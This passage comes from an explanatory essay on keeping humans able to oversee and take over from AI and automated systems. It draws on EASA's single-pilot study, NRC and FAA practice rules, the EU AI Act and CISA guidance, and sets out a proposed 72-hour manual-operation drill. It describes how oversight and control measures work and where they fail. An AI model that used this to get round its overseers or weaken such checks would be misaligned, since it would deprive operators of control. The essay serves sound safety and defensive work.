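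This reply is hard to refute, because whenever oversight fails, a defender can say that one of the conditions was missing. A company could test it by providing the conditions first and then measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. Green doubts that training and better design would fully solve the problem, for the same reason that Bainbridge thought monitoring a computer's decisions was impossible.

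Defenders can also reply that a few errors matter much more than the rest. In the example where the insurance reviewer raises monthly errors from 200 to 236, suppose each additional error costs $500, for a total of $18,000 a month. If she also stops one mistaken payment of $1 million a year, she saves about $83,000 a month and is still worth having. But people are especially likely to miss rare errors, so a company can't assume she would stop that payment and would have to test her separately on large errors.

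### One pilot awake in the cockpit

A company that wants to remove a person could also be required to prove that doing so is safe. European rules require two pilots on commercial jets. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise on long flights while the other slept, so that airlines would need fewer pilots. They argued that advanced automation, along with new procedures and training, could make up for the absent pilot. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, studied the proposal before changing its rules.

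Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined whether a proposal to leave one pilot alone for two to two and a half hours would be as safe as flying with two pilots. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. Pilots may already take turns to nap in the cockpit, but only for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully.

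In one experiment, crews struggled to work as a team again when they had to end a pilot's rest early, partly because that pilot had lost track of the flight. The experiment found no effect of sleepiness on the crews' performance, but it had few participants, and earlier research suggests that sleepiness after waking can last up to 35 minutes. In the other experiment, most participants had trouble following the rule that a woken pilot must wait before taking part. Several said a fixed waiting time was unrealistic in an emergency.

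The second pilot also checks the first. On Air France 447, one co-pilot gave the other some warnings, and a pilot flying alone would not have had even those.

EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. Its main concerns were fatigue, sleepiness after waking, the loss of cross-checks, the difficulty of detecting when a lone pilot is incapacitated, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. It decided to focus its rulemaking on new cockpit technology that airlines would first use with two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if that experience shows the technology makes flying safer. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation welcomed the outcome but called it "not a final verdict". The federation represents people whose jobs depend on the decision,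 and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots.

The conclusion leaves open whether flying with one pilot would cause crashes. The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of some of the systems that would support the pilots, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. The second pilot stayed because the manufacturers' side had to prove that the plan was safe. If EASA had needed to prove that it was dangerous, the same lack of evidence could have let the plan go ahead. A company that replaces its reviewers with an AI agent usually doesn't have to prove that the change is safe.

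### What a reviewer needs

To be useful, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. If the insurance reviewer reads only the AI's summary of a claim, she can't notice facts it leaves out, so she needs the original documents. Closer attention would not have been enough at Three Mile Island or Milford Haven, where operators relied on misleading instruments.

She also needs enough time to check each claim. If a claim takes five minutes, 10,000 claims a month take 833 hours, or the work of about five people. One person working 160 hours a month can check only 1,920 of them, or 19%. If a company gives her all 10,000, about 1.7% of claims will still be wrong, however conscientious she is.

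The company could hire four more reviewers or choose more carefully which claims its current reviewer reads. Suppose a program sends her the riskiest fifth of the claims, which contains 70% of the errors. She corrects 112 of those 140 errors, which leaves 88 errors across all the claims, a rate of 0.88%. She should also read a few random claims from the rest, because otherwise nobody would notice if the program began to miss a new kind of error.

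A claims reviewer needs the authority to stop a claim without asking permission or being penalised for the delay. If the AI is usually more accurate than she is, it may be safer to let her hold a claim for a second opinion than to let her change the decision herself. A mistaken hold then delays the claim but doesn't lead to a wrong payment. Holding a decision works less well in an aircraft or a chemical plant, where waiting may be the most dangerous choice.

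Finally, she needs enough skill to be right when she disagrees with the AI. She can be less accurate than the AI on average and still help, as long as she overrules it mainly when it is wrong. The company can test this by giving a sample of their disagreements to an expert who doesn't know which decision was whose. If she is right more often than the AI in the sample, her changes reduce errors. In the example where she corrected 160 decisions and spoiled 196, she was right in only 45% of the disagreements, so the company would have made fewer errors by leaving the AI's decisions alone.

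## How rules and drills keep people able to take over

Most companies don't have to show that the people who oversee an automated system could do its work. In nuclear power and aviation, however, regulators impose recent-practice rules, which allow a person to do a job only if they have performed it a set number of times within a recent period. Other rules only require a company to put a competent person in charge of oversight. A supervisor who hasn't run the process by hand for three years might satisfy a rule like that and still be unable to take over when the automation fails.

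### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*) require them to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, before they can return.

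A reactor running steadily at full power needs few adjustments, so an operator could spend all 56 hours on shift watching it, which would not prepare them for an emergency. The rules therefore also require continuous training in cycles of no more than two years, with a written exam and a yearly operating test.

The standard training programme lists 27 exercises, and each plant uses the ones that suit its design. Operators do 12 of them every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor, changing its power by hand, and responding to a loss of coolant or electricity. They do the other 15 every two years, including one in which an automatic system that controls the nuclear reaction fails. Operators who do badly get extra training.

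These requirements are less strict than they appear. The NRC can approve a different programme in place of the list if the plant's owner bases it on a systematic analysis of what the job requires. Supervisors get credit for directing an exercise without operating the controls themselves. The owner can also run the exams and tests itself and certify that its operators passed, though the NRC may hold its own. Because every US power reactor follows the same rules, it is hard to tell how much the rules contribute to the industry's good safety record.

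The NRC now checks this training less closely. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC cut resources for safety inspections by about 38%. The NRC narrowed the inspection of operator training that it does every two years. It will also inspect less often how plants evaluate their emergency drills, every two years instead of every year. Operators still have to practise as much as before. The NRC reviewed two decades of results first, and the inspection procedures it abolished had found few problems. But if an owner's tests gradually become easier, inspectors will probably take longer to notice.

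Further changes are possible. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a list from March 2026, includes a planned proposal affecting the regulations on operators' licences. gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that in September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight for existing and new plants. The practice requirements were still in force in early August.

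### What three landings leave out

Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A pilot who hasn't done so must make three of each under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

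All of this can happen in an approved simulator. For relief pilots on international routes, who take over while others rest, regaining their landing status in a simulator is a routine chore, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

The rule ensures that pilots get some recent practice in taking off and landing, but very little in flying by hand. A pilot who makes only the minimum number of takeoffs and landings, and flies by hand for five minutes each time, gets about two hours of hand flying a year, all of it near the ground. The crew of Air France 447 needed to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. Landings also give little practice in the mental skills that Casner's pilots struggled with most.

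The wording is stricter for smaller carriers. eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* requires the captain of a passenger flight to have made three recent takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". That wording prevents two pilots from claiming the same landing, but the rule doesn't mention the autopilot either.

Airline pilots also take regular simulator checks that include some hand flying, so the landing rule isn't their only safeguard. Still, in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. It cited an increase in manual handling errors, and reasoned that continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skill. The PARC/CAST working group made a similar recommendation later that year, but neither was binding.

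In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, reviewed the results of the FAA's advice to airlines. Gan and Gan report that the auditors found the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots remained proficient in manual flight. The agency was also poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't tell whether airlines had followed the advice.

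The FAA has closed part of the gap. Since March 2019 it has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The crew of Air France 447 failed at both tasks. In 2022 the FAA also published non-binding guidance on manual flying. The recent-practice rule, in the version in force in July 2026, still counts only takeoffs and landings.

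A minimum amount of hand flying at cruising altitude would be hard to fit into ordinary flights. Aircraft at that altitude may pass only 1,000 feet above one another, so crews normally have to let the autopilot hold the altitude. Pilots would need to practice in simulators instead. At lower altitudes, airlines could measure hand flying cheaply, because flight recorders already register whether the autopilot is on.

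### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the design must help them remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require those people to have practiced recently.

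Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how these people stay competent when the AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they can manage when the AI isn't working. A company might give its overseers a half-day course when it installs the system and never test them. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since Skitka's students who had learned about it missed as many events as those who hadn't when the aid gave no prompt.

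The word "competence" could still matter in court, because after an accident a company would struggle to argue that an overseer who had never run the process without AI was competent. But this gives the company a reason to prepare only if it expects an accident and a lawsuit, whereas a reactor operator who fails the yearly test faces consequences immediately.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

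Many of the systems that could cause operational accidents may not fall under the Act's oversight duties. The Act's list of uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general. An AI like the one at Yokkaichi, which adjusts valves while separate equipment handles safety, might fall outside the list. Most agents that write or deploy code would too.

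### Advice for plants that use AI

The most specific official advice on AI in industrial plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices, such as a plant's control system, that monitor or control physical equipment.

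The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise companies to train operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration or voltage readings or what they can see and hear.

CISA and its partners advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They also recommend setting thresholds at which a plant stops using the AI, and updating emergency procedures to include ways of bypassing it.

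The plant can then return to conventional automation or to manual control. Conventional automation is easier where it works, because operators don't have to do everything by hand. It was not an option for the two valves at Yokkaichi, because neither PID nor advanced process control had been able to control them.

Keeping a person in the loop only partly maintains human training, which the agencies also list among its benefits. An operator who approves the AI's valve settings gets no practice in choosing one from scratch or in steadying the column afterwards.

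All of this guidance is voluntary. The agencies don't recommend a minimum number of practice hours or a test of workers' skill without the AI, so a plant could follow the guidance by writing a procedure for switching off the AI and never practicing it.

### A proposed 72-hour drill

A 2026 proposal would require chemical plants to prove that their staff can run them for 72 hours without AI while staying within agreed limits for safety and quality. The proposal is one person's suggestion, illustrated with an invented scenario, and does not describe drills that plants have carried out. It is useful mainly because it turns a vague promise of human control into steps that a plant could test.

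The plant first writes down the conditions that end the AI's control. These include missing or corrupted sensor data, valves that swing back and forth after the AI adjusts them, and a pressure or level close to the point where the safety system would act. When any of these occurs, operators switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice. They can also do this on suspicion, for example when the AI's advice conflicts with what they see on the plant.

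The operator at the control desk has the authority to turn off the AI immediately, without consulting the team that manages it. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off and whether to shut down the unit. Security staff investigate the fault but can't overrule an urgent safety decision. Settling these roles in advance would have made the operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi unnecessary.

The staff then have to bring the unit under stable manual control within a set time. They keep their usual displays, alarms and written procedures, and the safety instrumented system stays on. They lose the AI's suggested settings, and if the AI also sorted the alarms, they now see all of them. In the invented scenario, newer operators don't know the column's normal settings because they have never run it without AI.

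The proposal gives 30 minutes as an example time limit, but each plant would have to set its own based on how quickly its process can become dangerous. In the earlier example, a vessel overflows 20 minutes after a valve sticks, so a crew could meet a 30-minute limit and still have the accident.

Once the unit is stable, the staff keep running it by hand for the rest of the 72 hours. The full 72 hours cover six 12-hour shifts, so the plant can't pass just because its most experienced operator is on duty.

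After a real failure, engineers must find the cause and check the AI's data and model before they restore it. The AI then returns in advisory mode, in which people still run the unit and compare its suggestions with their own decisions. It gets control back only if the comparison goes well. Operators should write down their decision before they see the AI's suggestion, so that the suggestion can't influence them.

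Seventy-two hours won't suit every plant. If a unit can stop safely in ten minutes and the company can afford to leave it idle, its staff mainly need to know how to stop and restart it. An electricity grid has to keep running, so its operators may need to manage without AI for longer.

### The cost and danger of practising on a live plant

Suppose an AI controller saves a plant $5,000 a day. A 72-hour drill without it would lose $15,000 in savings and require $10,000 of extra staff time, so two drills a year would cost $50,000. In the earlier example of the overfilling column, operators who can respond to alarms cut accidents from one every 1,000 years to one every 10,000. If an accident costs $100 million, keeping the operators able to respond is worth an average of $90,000 a year, which is more than the drills cost.

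If the drills reduce the operators' chance of failing only from 100% to 50%, the benefit falls to $50,000 and the company just breaks even. The result depends on how much the drills improve the operators' response, which a plant has to measure. A company that bears only part of the $100 million has less reason to hold drills.

Drills on a live process can also cause accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply, after operators had disabled several safety systems. The reactor's design was dangerous too, but the disabled systems show why staff should switch off only the AI during a drill.

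The added risk can be small if the safety systems stay on. Suppose the column overfills once in ten years under the AI and once a year under manual control. Six days of drills a year would then raise the number of faults by about 15%, and the other protective layers would still stop nearly all of them. A plant can reduce the risk by starting with one unit on a quiet day, keeping extra experienced staff nearby and agreeing beforehand when to end the drill.

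### Simulators

Some emergencies are too dangerous to practise on real equipment. Reactor operators, for example, use a simulator to practise responding to a loss of coolant.

The nuclear industry was slow to trust simulators. The NRC recalled in the Federal Register (2001) that the industry and the public had once cited problems with the technology and the small number of simulators that matched a particular plant. In 1987 the NRC formally required licence applicants to make five significant changes to the power or nuclear reaction of an actual reactor.

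Applicants can now make these changes on a simulator that closely matches their plant. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, requires the owner to keep testing the simulator for as long as it is in use and to retain each set of results for up to four years. Owners replace pumps and adjust limits, so operators will train on an outdated version of the plant if the simulator isn't updated too.

If operators at Yokkaichi practised on the simulator used to train the AI, and the simulator misrepresented how the column behaves in heavy rain, they could learn the same mistake as the AI they are supposed to take over from. Comparing the simulator with records of real disturbances would help to find such errors.

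Simulator practice can work very well for particular skills. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training. They add that a company has to check, for each task, whether its exercises cover the range of cases people would meet in routine work.

The cheapest alternative is a walk-through, in which operators stand at the controls and explain what they would do. The reactor rules permit this for some emergency training. It can reveal that an operator doesn't know the procedure, but not whether they could carry it out in time. A sensible programme would use simulators for dangerous failures and the real plant for ordinary manual control, much as reactor operator training does.

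### How to tell whether a drill works

An unexpected failure on a simulator is a better test of whether a crew can take over than attendance records, which show only that people took part. Trainers can measure how long the crew takes to notice the failure and stabilise the process, and whether the crew crosses a safety limit in the meantime. If the crew knows in advance when the AI will be switched off, the drill can't show whether they would notice a failure.

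A plant that holds yearly drills should test people just before the next drill is due. A crew tested the week after a drill will probably do better than the same crew eleven months later, and the AI can fail at any time.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that crews can take over reliably. By the 3/*n* rule, crews would have to handle about 30 surprise failures in a row without a mistake to show that they fail less than 1 time in 10, the figure in the column example. A plant with five crews, each tested twice a year, would need three years to run that many tests. Companies with similar plants could get an answer sooner by pooling their results.

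Even 30 successes wouldn't show that the drills helped, because the crews might have done as well without them. To find out, a company could randomly assign some crews to practise every three months and others once a year, then give them all the same surprise failures. The people who score the tests shouldn't know which crews practised more. If both groups do equally well, the company can save money by drilling less often.

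Managers also have to be willing to see crews fail drills. Rewarding supervisors for a perfect record gives them a reason to choose easy drills and announce them in advance. When a crew can't stabilise the column in a simulator, managers learn of a weakness while it is still easy to fix.
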